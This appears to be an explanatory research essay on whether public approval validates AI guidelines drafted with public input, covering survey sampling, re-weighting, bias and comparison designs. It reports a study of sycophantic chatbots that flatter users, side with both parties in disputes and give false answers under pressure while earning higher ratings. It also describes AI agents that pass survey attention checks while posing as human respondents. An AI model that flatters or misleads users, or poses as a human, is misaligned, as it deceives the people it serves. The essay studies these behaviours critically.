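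They also depend on a person or model deciding whether an answer meets a criterion. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core rubric called for a neutral tone without personal opinions and also for an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many people would find hard to combine.

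GPT-5's chat version still received credit for both, although its reply left a blank for the family's own belief and recommended respect for people who are different, which hardly affirms moral legitimacy. It lost points for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and for not including enough conversation starters and a script.

Hitzig and colleagues see an advantage in a score that can be inspected like this. Anyone who objects to the criterion about unconditional love can remove it and check whether the models' ranking changes. That is an improvement on a bare preference, which can't be broken down by criterion. But a parent could object to half the criteria and still like the answer, or accept all four and find the answer too long.

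Length is a particular concern with this method. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise its score might produce wordy answers that address each criterion only superficially. They describe the score as a tool for diagnosis and research, not an objective measure of quality. When people are deeply split on a prompt, a low score may mean only that there was no single preference to match.

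The criteria also have weaknesses. The ready-made ones may have influenced what participants thought to write, and language models helped decide which criteria were unclear or redundant. OpenAI generated the prompts to raise disputes about values, and in 41% of the original assessments, participants said they were "not at all likely" to ask a chatbot such a question. The results may therefore not carry over to more ordinary requests, such as help with a cover letter.

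Criteria that people write while comparing answers may also leave out things they care about. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for preferring particular answers with general statements about how AI should behave. The reasons focused on directness and helpfulness, while the general statements mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. Some of this contrast may be due to the use of separate datasets, in which different people answered different questions. But it could also arise because people have no need to ask for safety when all the answers they are comparing are safe. A rubric based on their reasons could then predict choices among those answers but fail to cover the worst fault of another model.

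### Other tests of publicly guided models

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used paid US raters from the Surge AI platform rather than a new representative sample. The raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between answers from Anthropic's publicly guided model and those from a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

Several studies from 2026 include some elements of a direct test. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) evaluates models trained on people's preferences, with weights intended to approximate the US adult population. The models answered 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses in the public constitution from Anthropic's project. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers, so the result shows which ones a single model judged to fit the public's text best, and people might have ranked them differently.

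In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 participants talked to four models and compared them. The researchers had tuned one of the models on the pooled preferences of participants in an earlier study. Participants wrote their own messages and chose how long to spend with each model, which is much closer to ordinary use than ranking prepared answers. But all 530 had given their preferences in the earlier study, so they were not a new sample.

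Bell and colleagues recruited 101 new people but asked them about two lists of principles. One list drew on the reasons people had given for their preferences and on their general values, and the other only on which answers they had preferred. Participants strongly favoured the first list. Bell and colleagues then trained a model on each list. The two models performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, although the first put much more emphasis on ethics and safety in its answers. Participants did not compare the models' answers, so the study doesn't show which model they would prefer.

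In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people took part in dividing a budget for AI safety and then judged the process, rather than a new text or an assistant's answers. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but participants liked having an AI agent speak for them better than giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. This is evidence about how people want to participate, but it can't show whether outsiders would accept what the participants produced.

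Even if new respondents approve of a guideline, a model's answers may not follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and no training can cover every situation users bring up. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios for measuring how closely its models comply. Researchers could use tests like these to check whether answers follow a change that the public asked for. To find out whether people prefer those answers, they would have to ask new respondents to compare them with answers from before the change.

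## Who is in the new sample, and who is missing?

In the 2023 vote, 75% of the new respondents supported the medical policy, but they were far more enthusiastic about AI than Americans in general. Correcting for this difference alone lowers support to about 66%. Many of the studies described so far found their new respondents through opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take paid surveys, so other approval rates may be too high for the same reason.

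### How Prolific fills a quota

Researchers can ask Prolific for a US sample that matches the population on age, sex and either ethnicity or political party. If they choose party, Prolific divides people into 30 subgroups (five age brackets, two sexes and three affiliations) and gives each subgroup places in proportion to its share of the population. Prolific members then fill those places according to their answers to screening questions. A subgroup whose share comes to less than one place still gets one, so a single person may represent an entire subgroup.

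If 5% of adults are Republican women aged 55 or over, a sample of 1,000 has 50 places for them, but the quota doesn't control which women fill those places. They will be women who have joined an online platform and are willing to answer questions on a screen for money. If such women like AI more than other Republican women their age, the sample will overstate how much the public likes AI, even though every quota is full.

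Prolific acknowledges that its samples match the population only on the chosen characteristics. Konya and colleagues recruited their samples with quotas based on the census, but some large gaps remained. In the medical vote, 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population, and 41% had no religion, compared with 24%. Prolific's current ethnicity quota has no separate category for Hispanic people, which may explain why they were underrepresented.

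Correcting such gaps can also raise approval. People with no education beyond high school made up 53% of the sample but only 38% of the population, and they liked the medical policy less than any other education group did. Weighting the sample to match the population on education raises support from 75% to about 76%, as does weighting it on religion instead. Someone who checked only education and religion would conclude that the published figure was slightly too low.

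Attitudes to AI are a bigger problem. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports a late-2024 survey of 1,510 people from Prolific's "Representative Sample" and 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other panels. In the Prolific sample, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the other sample. The Prolific sample also saw less risk in AI, and 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% in the other sample. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the disagreement between the samples, so the researchers doubt that statistical adjustment could remove it. The second sample also came from online panels and isn't a perfect standard, but it matched the census on education and income, and Prolific's did not.

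### Are random samples more accurate?

The usual alternative is to draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there by post. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three panels built this way with three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 people surveyed in 2021. The researchers weighted all six samples the same way and checked the results against 28 figures from government data on subjects such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random panels by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the average error was 11.2 points for the opt-in samples and 3.6 for the random panels.

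An error of 5.8 points is more than twice the standard margin of error for 75% approval among 1,000 people. Pew did not name the companies, so Prolific may do better or worse than this average. The 28 figures were also mostly facts about people's lives, and there is no official figure for how many Americans approve of a chatbot guideline.

Some of the error comes from people who click through surveys for the reward without reading the questions. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested 11,114 opt-in respondents with questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one such question. These respondents matter for approval checks because they tend to say yes to everything. Their effect is

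observed approval = (1 − c) × s + c × a

where c is the share of bogus respondents, s is approval among sincere respondents and a is approval among bogus ones. Suppose 66% of sincere respondents approve of a policy and all the bogus ones do. If 7% of the sample is bogus, which is the share of Mercer's respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions, observed approval is 68%. If 18% is bogus, it is 72%. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of these habitual yes-sayers from 7% to 1%. Mercer's respondents came from a marketplace that pools many sources, and a single panel that checks identities may have fewer bogus members.

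Random samples have a weakness too, because hardly anyone replies. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, put current response rates at 1.6% to 3.4% for the most rigorous surveys and argue that the few who answer are unlikely to be typical. They note that all 81 random-sample polls in one analysis of the 2020 presidential race overestimated Joe Biden's vote. Enns and Marshall, who work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample, also object that Pew tested opt-in samples with simple quotas when better methods exist. That is a fair defence of the better methods, but Prolific offers simple quotas, so Pew's comparison is still relevant to the 2023 votes.

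According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, opt-in and random polls may give similar results on how all adults feel about something like the president's performance. An opt-in online panel is less likely to be typical of the public on AI. Pew recruits its random panel by sending letters to random addresses, which at least reach people who avoid computers, so its panel is the more believable source for how Americans feel about AI.

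### Re-weighting the medical vote

Konya and colleagues asked their voters whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, a question Pew also asks. They published the level of support for the medical policy among voters who gave each answer.

| Feeling about AI | Share of voters | Share of US adults (Pew, 2023) | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 31% | 10% | 87% |
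| Equally excited and concerned | 43% | 36% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 26% | 52% | 54% |

Multiplying each group's support by its share of the voters gives back the published result:

0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54 = 74.6

Re-weighting replaces the voters' shares with the national ones:

0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54 = 64.9

The national shares add up to 98%, because a few people gave Pew no answer, so the last step is to divide the sum by 0.98, which gives about 66%. Konya and colleagues say true support could be "as much as 10%" lower than they measured, which fits the sum before this division.

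The new figure is also less precise. Each concerned voter now counts as about two people and each excited voter as about a third of one, so the result depends more on the roughly 260 concerned voters. This raises the margin of error from 2.7 points to about 3.5.

Most of the lost support turns into opposition. The share of people against the policy rises from 12% to 18%, and the share who are unsure from 13% to 16%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

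Konya and colleagues list three assumptions behind this correction: Pew's figures are exact, attitudes did not change between Pew's survey and the vote, and only excitement about AI needs adjusting. The first two are close enough to true. For example, if Pew's share of concerned people were two points too high, the answer would change by only about half a point.

The third is much harder to believe. It implies that a worried person who has joined Prolific votes like a worried person who never would. Enns and Marshall explain that if the few members of an under-represented group who do answer are unusual, giving them more weight makes the survey rely even more on unusual people. If support among concerned Americans were really 44% instead of 54%, overall support would be about 61%.

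Majority support is fairly safe, though. If the other two groups' figures are right, the total would drop below half only if fewer than 24% of concerned Americans supported the policy.

The policies on wars and vaccines, with 81% and 78% support, probably need a similar correction, since their voters were almost as unusual in their excitement about AI. Its size depends on how strongly feelings about AI affected the votes, but Konya and colleagues break down votes by those feelings only for the medical policy.

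### Has the result aged?

In June 2026, 9% of US adults were more excited than concerned, 37% felt both equally and 52% were more concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Putting these shares into the same sum gives

(0.09 × 87 + 0.37 × 78 + 0.52 × 54) / 0.98 = 66.1

which is practically the 2023 answer. Most of the rise in concern came earlier. With Pew's figures for 2021, when only 37% were more concerned than excited, the sum gives about 71%.

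The national total has stayed steady, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions by nearly the same amount. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. If people with the same feelings about AI vote alike at every age, support for the medical policy would have fallen from about 69% to 66% in the younger group and risen from about 64% to 67% in the older one. A three-year-old list of which groups like a policy least may therefore be out of date even when the figure for overall support isn't.

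The calculation also assumes that support within each attitude group has stayed at 87%, 78% and 54%. That is doubtful, because people may be worried about different things now. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and someone worried about jobs may not object to a rule about first aid.

Views about AI in medicine are a more direct guide, but they could lead people to support or oppose the policy. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults are uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% are comfortable. Someone who is uncomfortable might like the policy because it tells assistants not to diagnose general complaints, or dislike it because it lets them give CPR instructions. The 66% is therefore an estimate of how a more typical public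 would have voted in 2023, and an estimate for 2026 would require a new vote.

### The lowest of 19 scores

Bridging support is the lowest approval rate in any demographic group, and chance lowers it even in a perfect sample. The size of the drop depends on how many groups there are and how large they are.

Suppose that 19 separate groups of 250 people all truly support a policy at 75%. Each group's score has a standard error of 2.7 points, so any one group has only about a 4% chance of scoring 70% or lower. But the chance that at least one of the 19 does so is

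1 − 0.96¹⁹ ≈ 0.54

On average, the lowest of 19 such scores falls about 1.84 standard errors, or five points, below the true figure. A project that checks more groups, or smaller ones, will get a lower score even if it is just as popular. The lowest score would average about 69% with 50 groups of 250, and about 67% with 19 groups of 100. Comparing the bridging support of two projects that divided people up differently therefore makes little sense.

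The real groups overlap, so their scores are partly correlated. The groups also range from about 100 people to nearly 700, so the same score can reflect a real difference in one group and chance in another.

Women and Black voters both supported the medical policy at 70%. The gap between women and men is more than three times its standard error. If the two groups were equally supportive, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand votes. But there were only about 150 Black voters, so their score is 1.4 standard errors below the overall 75%, which could easily be chance. The lowest support for the policy on wars was 75%, among about 120 members of non-Christian religions. That is 1.7 standard errors below the overall 81%, about as far below as chance would put the lowest of 19 equally supportive groups.

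Small groups can also end up without a score of their own. Konya and colleagues defined their groups so that each had at least 100 people. They had only about 70 Hispanic voters per policy, so they counted them under "other", which left a fifth of the population without a separate score. On some opt-in panels, a separate score might not have helped much. In Mercer's survey, the share of respondents caught by trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among self-described Hispanic respondents than among white ones. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents who claim to be Hispanic, so the group's score could partly reflect answers from people outside it.

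The remedy is to choose the important groups in advance and recruit enough people from each. For a margin of error of three percentage points at 75% support, that takes about 800 people per group, nearly as many as the 2023 votes had in total.

### People the panel can't reach

Some people had no chance of joining the sample. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process works only for publics that are mostly online and comfortable with technology. It also relies on typed text, so a dialogue in English excludes people who read English poorly. The researchers suggest including more people through in-person help, voice calls and familiar messaging apps.

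Pew has dealt with part of this problem by letting members of its random panel answer by phone. For its earlier online-only surveys, it gave tablets and data plans to people without internet at home (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The possible damage depends on how many people are missing. If a share u of the public can't take part and a share s of the rest approve, approval in the whole public must lie between

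(1 − u) × s and (1 − u) × s + u

If 66% of the people sampled approve and 5% of the population can't be reached, approval in the whole population could range from 63%, if every missing person would disapprove, to 68%, if every missing person would approve. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, but an average can hide a problem for the people left out. Someone who can't read the languages in which an assistant works best may need very different rules from someone who can.

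The same formula shows how much every survey depends on assumptions about people who don't answer. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 86% of the panel members invited took part, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 3% after counting those who declined to join the panel or dropped out. With 97% of people missing, 66% approval among respondents would be compatible with anything from 2% to 99% among everyone. Nobody takes that range seriously, because people who don't answer surveys surely resemble those who do in many ways, but drawing addresses at random doesn't prove that assumption.

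People in other countries are missing too, although many of them use the same assistants. Prolific offers representative samples only for the United States and the United Kingdom. CoVal's 297 new participants came from 31 countries, but an average of fewer than ten per country is too few to measure opinion in any one of them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement about AI across 37 countries. An American vote is weak evidence of opinion in other countries, even after re-weighting.

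### Answers written by AI

A newer worry is that some respondents aren't people. Westwood built an AI agent that takes surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that this shows what an agent can do with one survey, not how many agents are taking surveys. An agent on a real platform would also need an account with a believable history and would have to get past the platform's checks for suspicious patterns across many surveys. Their distinction between ability and prevalence is still a good one, even though one of the five authors works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published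 Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

Measurements of AI use in online surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't examine. In a test, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. The test was small enough that the detector could still misjudge about 2% of either kind, and it might do worse against an agent designed to fool it.

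In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests for AI agents on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed. Of the humans they tested in person, 2.4% failed. If online humans fail at the same rate and the tests catch every agent, the share of agents ranges from about 4% to 40% across the platforms. The true shares may be lower, because people alone at home probably pay less attention than people in a room with a researcher.

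Agents affect an approval rate by the same formula as bogus respondents. If 66% of humans approve and every agent does, a sample with 4% agents would show 67% approval, and one with 40% agents would show 80%. Agents might also disapprove, which would lower the result, or approve at the same rate as humans, which would leave it unchanged. The choice of platform therefore matters much more than a general estimate of how common agents are.

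People who use a chatbot to help with their answers are a separate and probably more common problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Chatbot help matters most when the public is writing guidelines, since a collective dialogue begins with open questions. If many participants paste in a chatbot's opinion, the organisers could end up with a policy that a chatbot largely wrote, and sincere new voters might still approve of it. A final vote takes only a few clicks, so people have less reason to ask a chatbot for help, though an agent could still cast one.

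The 2023 votes took place before AI agents could easily operate a web browser, so automated voters are unlikely to have affected them much. Future checks will need better defences than reading the answers for signs of AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors do little better than chance when an agent imitates a person with a background and consistent opinions. Combining clues from the respondent's behaviour across the survey worked better, though an agent's owner can instruct it to hide any single clue.

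*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends recording keystrokes and asking respondents directly about AI use. The direct question can help because the agents in its experiments often admitted to being AI and declined surveys meant for humans, though a fraudster could presumably instruct them to do neither.

Random panels have a simpler defence because cheating on them earns little money. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five automated accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but only $22 from its own panel, where each person has one account and receives fewer than two surveys a month. Opt-in platforms have to rely on checks instead. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company verifies members' identity documents, has monitored whole surveys for non-human behaviour since February 2026, and refunds researchers double for any response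 found to come from an AI agent. An identity check makes it harder to open many accounts, but a real person can pass it and then let an agent answer the questions.

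## Would respondents have approved of something else just as readily?

Even a perfect sample can't show that public input improved a text. Suppose every adult in the country votes on a chatbot policy that members of the public helped to write, and 75% support it. A policy that the company's staff wrote alone in an afternoon might have won 75% too. Giving the public's input the credit takes a longer argument:

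1. New respondents approve of the output.
2. They would have approved less of an output made without the public's input.
3. So the public's input made the output more representative.

A single approval rate is evidence that people like the text they were shown, but not that they would have liked another text less, since they never saw one. Even if they did prefer it to another text, the reason could be better prose or a reassuring story about who wrote it, rather than a closer match with their views.

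### A charter that developers wrote

Apertus is a family of open language models from two Swiss universities and their partners. Its developers wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of eleven articles, meant to reflect Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. According to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), they then recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific and a university laboratory and asked them how far AI chatbots should follow each article.

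The developers report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding people who answered "neutral" or "unsure", although the rates they list for the eleven articles average 96.4%. Including the neutral and unsure answers lowers agreement to 91%. This choice affects comparisons between surveys, since excluding undecided voters would also raise support for the 2023 medical policy from 75% to 86%.

About nine in ten answers favoured a text that the public had no part in drafting. The least popular article, on educating users without giving licensed professional advice, had 93% agreement, or 88% with the undecided counted. A similar clause in the medical policy, which ruled out diagnosis and treatment advice for general inquiries, had 63% agreement. These results show that a very high approval rate is not evidence of public drafting. The two surveys differ in country, wording and detail, so the comparison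 doesn't show that developers write more popular rules than the public does.

The developers say the results give them confidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". Perhaps it does, but its first article calls for clear, accurate and useful responses, which people in Portugal or Japan presumably want too. A survey in another country, or one that included an alternative charter, could have shown whether anything in the text suits the Swiss in particular.

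A second task, ranking the articles by importance, distinguished them better. Verified facts and sound reasoning came far ahead. Collective decision-making came near the bottom, although 95% of respondents with a view had agreed with that article too.

The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes using the charter in a final training stage for the smaller of two new models. A judge model compares each response with the charter and suggests how to follow it more closely. In 2025 the developers planned to open the charter to revision by other institutions and communities. If they do, a new sample of the public could compare the versions from before and after public input.

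### What a comparison output adds

Researchers can also have respondents judge a comparison output made without the public's guidelines. Ideally, that is the only difference, so the same people or model should draft both outputs, at the same length and with the same expert review. The one-prompt slate in the abortion study was a different kind of baseline because it also drew on participants' answers.

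In the weakest design, respondents answer yes or no to one text, as in the 2023 policy votes. In a better design, they rate the text and a baseline on the same scale, with both texts unlabeled and shown in random order. A generous panel will tend to rate both texts higher, but the gap between the ratings is still informative. This only works if the ratings have room to differ. When 97% of people agree with one text, a much better text can gain at most three percentage points.

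The best way to test a model's behaviour is to have new respondents choose between two answers to the same question, one from a model that follows the public's guidelines and one from a model that follows the company's. The respondents should not know which model wrote which answer, and they should be able to reject both.

After a tie, a project couldn't use its approval rate to argue that public input had made the text more representative. But a tie wouldn't prove the input worthless, because the developers may have guessed well. That is plausible, since rankings based on OpenAI's company-written Model Spec matched people's own about 80% of the time.

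### Statements with and without people's input

The most careful comparisons so far concern written summaries of opinion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. People in the UK, in groups of about five, each privately write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts 16 statements of the group's common ground, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election uses those rankings to pick one. Members can then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

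In 75 groups, a randomly chosen sixth member also wrote a statement and was promised a bonus if the group preferred it. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length.

Another 155 people from outside the groups judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the groups' preference for the machine's statements isn't good evidence that the machine represented them more fairly.

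Both writers were given the same opinions, so that comparison tests only the writer. Tessler and colleagues tested the effect of the input in another experiment. Earlier groups had preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, but people who have just written a critique may like a revision because they worked on it. The researchers asked 50 new groups to write critiques, then showed them statements from one version of the machine that was given the critiques and one that wasn't. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques, and the statements' length didn't explain the difference.

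*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on a forerunner of the machine. For some statements, the researchers silently left out the opinions of one or two group members. Those members rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale (95% range 0.21 to 0.73) than members whose opinions the model had read. Both sets of members rated the statements' quality similarly, so good writing alone doesn't explain the difference.

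This is good evidence that people approve less of a text made without their input, but it comes only from small groups in which each member contributed about a fifth of the opinions and then judged the result. Members of a fresh sample, like the people Bakker and colleagues left out, had no input into the text, so it will suit them only as far as they resemble the people who did.

### Conversations under four constitutions

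In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024) compared conversations instead of summaries. They had copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a doctor, a patient and a critic who advised the doctor between consultations. The critic worked from one of four constitutions: detailed best practices for talking to patients, a shorter guide to empathy, a bare request to give feedback to a doctor, or a baseline with no guidelines. Then 215 people from Prolific compared the final conversations in pairs.

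Raters preferred the best-practice conversations for building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. They saw no clear difference in how well the doctor gathered or gave information. The best-practice conversations did worse than those with no constitution at making sure patients knew how to look after their health. None of the four was a clear favourite overall, and many raters disliked wordy or overly emotional replies even when they rated those replies as more empathetic.

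Relying on votes about guidelines is risky because people may approve of a guideline but dislike the outputs it produces. Few people would vote against a rule telling a medical chatbot to respond to patients' emotions, but a chatbot that follows the rule diligently may be tiresome to talk to.

Nobody asked the public to write any of these constitutions, so the study is mainly useful as a template. A new version should fix two problems. The best-practice constitution came from the same framework as the questions put to raters, which gave it an advantage. Redgate and colleagues also used only eight conversations, one per constitution for each of two patients, so one unlucky conversation could have changed a result.

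### How the question shapes the answer

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this tendency with 53 questions, mostly about political facts and rumours, in the United States and China. Each respondent saw either a statement or its opposite, chosen at random. For 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the claim by agreeing with it than by rejecting its opposite.

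For example, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose. Only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not accept" it. If the pull towards agreeing is equally strong in both versions, it cancels out in the average:

corrected support = (p + r) / 2

size of the bias = (p − r) / 2

where p is the share who agree with the statement and r is the share who reject its opposite. Here the corrected support is 66% and the bias is 14 points. A vote on guidelines could use the same method, asking half the respondents whether assistants should follow a rule and the other half whether assistants should be free to ignore it.

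Hill and Roberts found this bias even after excluding people who failed attention checks, so removing careless respondents wouldn't solve the problem. Much of the bias may come from ordinary people who aren't sure what they think. Few people have a settled view on how a chatbot should rank medical evidence, so votes on guidelines are probably vulnerable to it.

One result from the 2023 medical vote suggests that agreement bias wasn't the main reason the policy got 75% support. Hill and Roberts found more of this bias among less educated people, but voters with a high-school education or less supported the policy least. The Apertus survey is more vulnerable to this bias, because "yes" favoured the charter in all eleven questions.

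Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends asking people to choose between two statements instead of asking whether they agree or disagree with one. A vote between the public's policy and a comparison policy would follow this advice, and respondents couldn't answer by simply saying yes.

Questions that leave out a policy's downsides also inflate support. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When Pew Research Center added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", support fell to 43%. Chatbot rules have downsides too. The vaccine policy's clause about sending users to a medical professional won 94% support, but it might have done worse if voters had also read that some users can't afford to see one.

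Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In a 2003 Pew poll, 37% of Americans supported legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the same rights as married couples, but support was 45% among people who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage, perhaps because the agreements seemed moderate by comparison. An extreme or badly written comparison output could make the public's text look better in the same way, so it should be a serious attempt at a good policy. Question order may also help explain why support for the 2023 policies rose after voters had rated them clause by clause.

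Background material can also change opinions. In one set of Tessler and colleagues' groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39% over a session with the Habermas Machine. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Participants spent much longer on the issues than someone voting on a chatbot policy would, but a shift half as large would still matter. A project could measure the effect by giving the background material to a random half of its respondents.

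Respondents may also approve of a text because they know the public helped write it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a group statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their own view. That can be a good reason to accept a policy, but telling people about the process might raise support for almost any text. In the 2023 votes, everyone read how the policy was developed, so the results can't show how much this affected support. Withholding that information from a random half of the voters would have allowed a comparison.

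### When people like the less accurate assistant

Even a well-designed comparison can favour the worse assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studied sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create an "objective" assistant that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. A fourth version had no special instructions.

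The four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective assistant ended up right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective assistant 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective assistant also scored lowest for satisfaction. It had been instructed to be respectful, so its lower scores weren't the result of instructions to be rude.

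The participants discussed policies such as a four-day working week and never saw the factual tests, so this doesn't show that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that the assistants differed in tone as well as in how much they agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective one disagreed with them. The study does show that a model can satisfy users without being accurate. A developer who saw only the ratings would have had no reason to suspect that the strongly sycophantic version gives false answers under pressure.

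The study also suggests why people might approve of a guideline but dislike the answers it produces. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality in AI, and the Swiss residents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first. A guideline telling assistants to put accuracy ahead of agreement would probably win a vote easily, but the assistant given that instruction got the lowest ratings.

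A defender of approval rates can reply that some questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, have no factually correct answer. Bakker and colleagues distinguish summaries, which are right or wrong depending on the facts in an article, from consensus statements, which have to reflect the opinions of the people they represent. People who dislike an assistant that argues with them about the four-day week aren't making a factual mistake.

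The reply is convincing for written summaries of opinion, because people are the best judges of whether a sentence captures their own view. It is weaker for guidelines and answers. Many guidelines cover factual matters, such as how to treat a burn, where a popular answer can injure someone. An answer about values can also be bad without being inaccurate. In another test, Naveed and Fain presented 1,591 personal conflicts from each side in turn. The strongly sycophantic assistant told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 63% of cases, compared with 19% for the objective one. Sometimes nobody is to blame, but that can hardly explain the difference. Two neighbours could both be pleased with such an assistant even though it had taken both sides of their quarrel and expressed no view they share.

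### How many people a comparison needs

Comparing two approval rates takes many more people than measuring one roughly. Suppose one group of new respondents rates the public's text and a separate group rates the comparison output. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For rates of 84% and 78%, like those in the abortion study, this is

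7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 670

people per group, or about 1,340 in all.

A study usually needs fewer people if the same people rate both texts. If 13% of people approved only of the public's text and 7% approved only of the other, about 430 people would be enough, but the abortion study had 100.

Larger differences need fewer respondents to detect. The 2023 policy votes had about 1,000 people each, so the organisers could have shown half the people in each vote a policy written without public input. With 500 people in each half, they would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 67% support. This would have required little beyond writing the second policy.

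A test of answers also needs many prompts. If 1,000 people compare the same two answers about a burnt hand, the result will be precise, but it won't show which model gives better advice about vaccines.

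## Does public approval mean that the public is represented?

If a large random sample prefers a chatbot policy that the public helped write over one the company wrote alone, the company might say that its chatbot represents the public. That claim could mean several things, and approval is good evidence for only some of them.

### Resemblance, approval and authorisation

Discussions of political representation often start from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished four views of it:

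- Descriptive: the representative resembles the people represented.
- Symbolic: those people accept the representative.
- Formalistic: the representative has gained the authority to act for them, for instance by winning an election, and they can hold the representative to account.
- Substantive: the representative acts in their interests.

In the AI projects, these views apply to different things. The generation sample can resemble the public, and the public can approve of the text. The public would have to authorise the company, because the company decides what the model does.

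A survey measures approval directly, and it can show how closely the participants resemble the population, at least on the traits and opinions that researchers ask about. But it can't show authorisation. A mayor who wins 52% of the vote gains power over everyone in the city, and voters can remove that mayor later. Supporting a chatbot policy in a survey doesn't give anyone power or let the respondent take power away.

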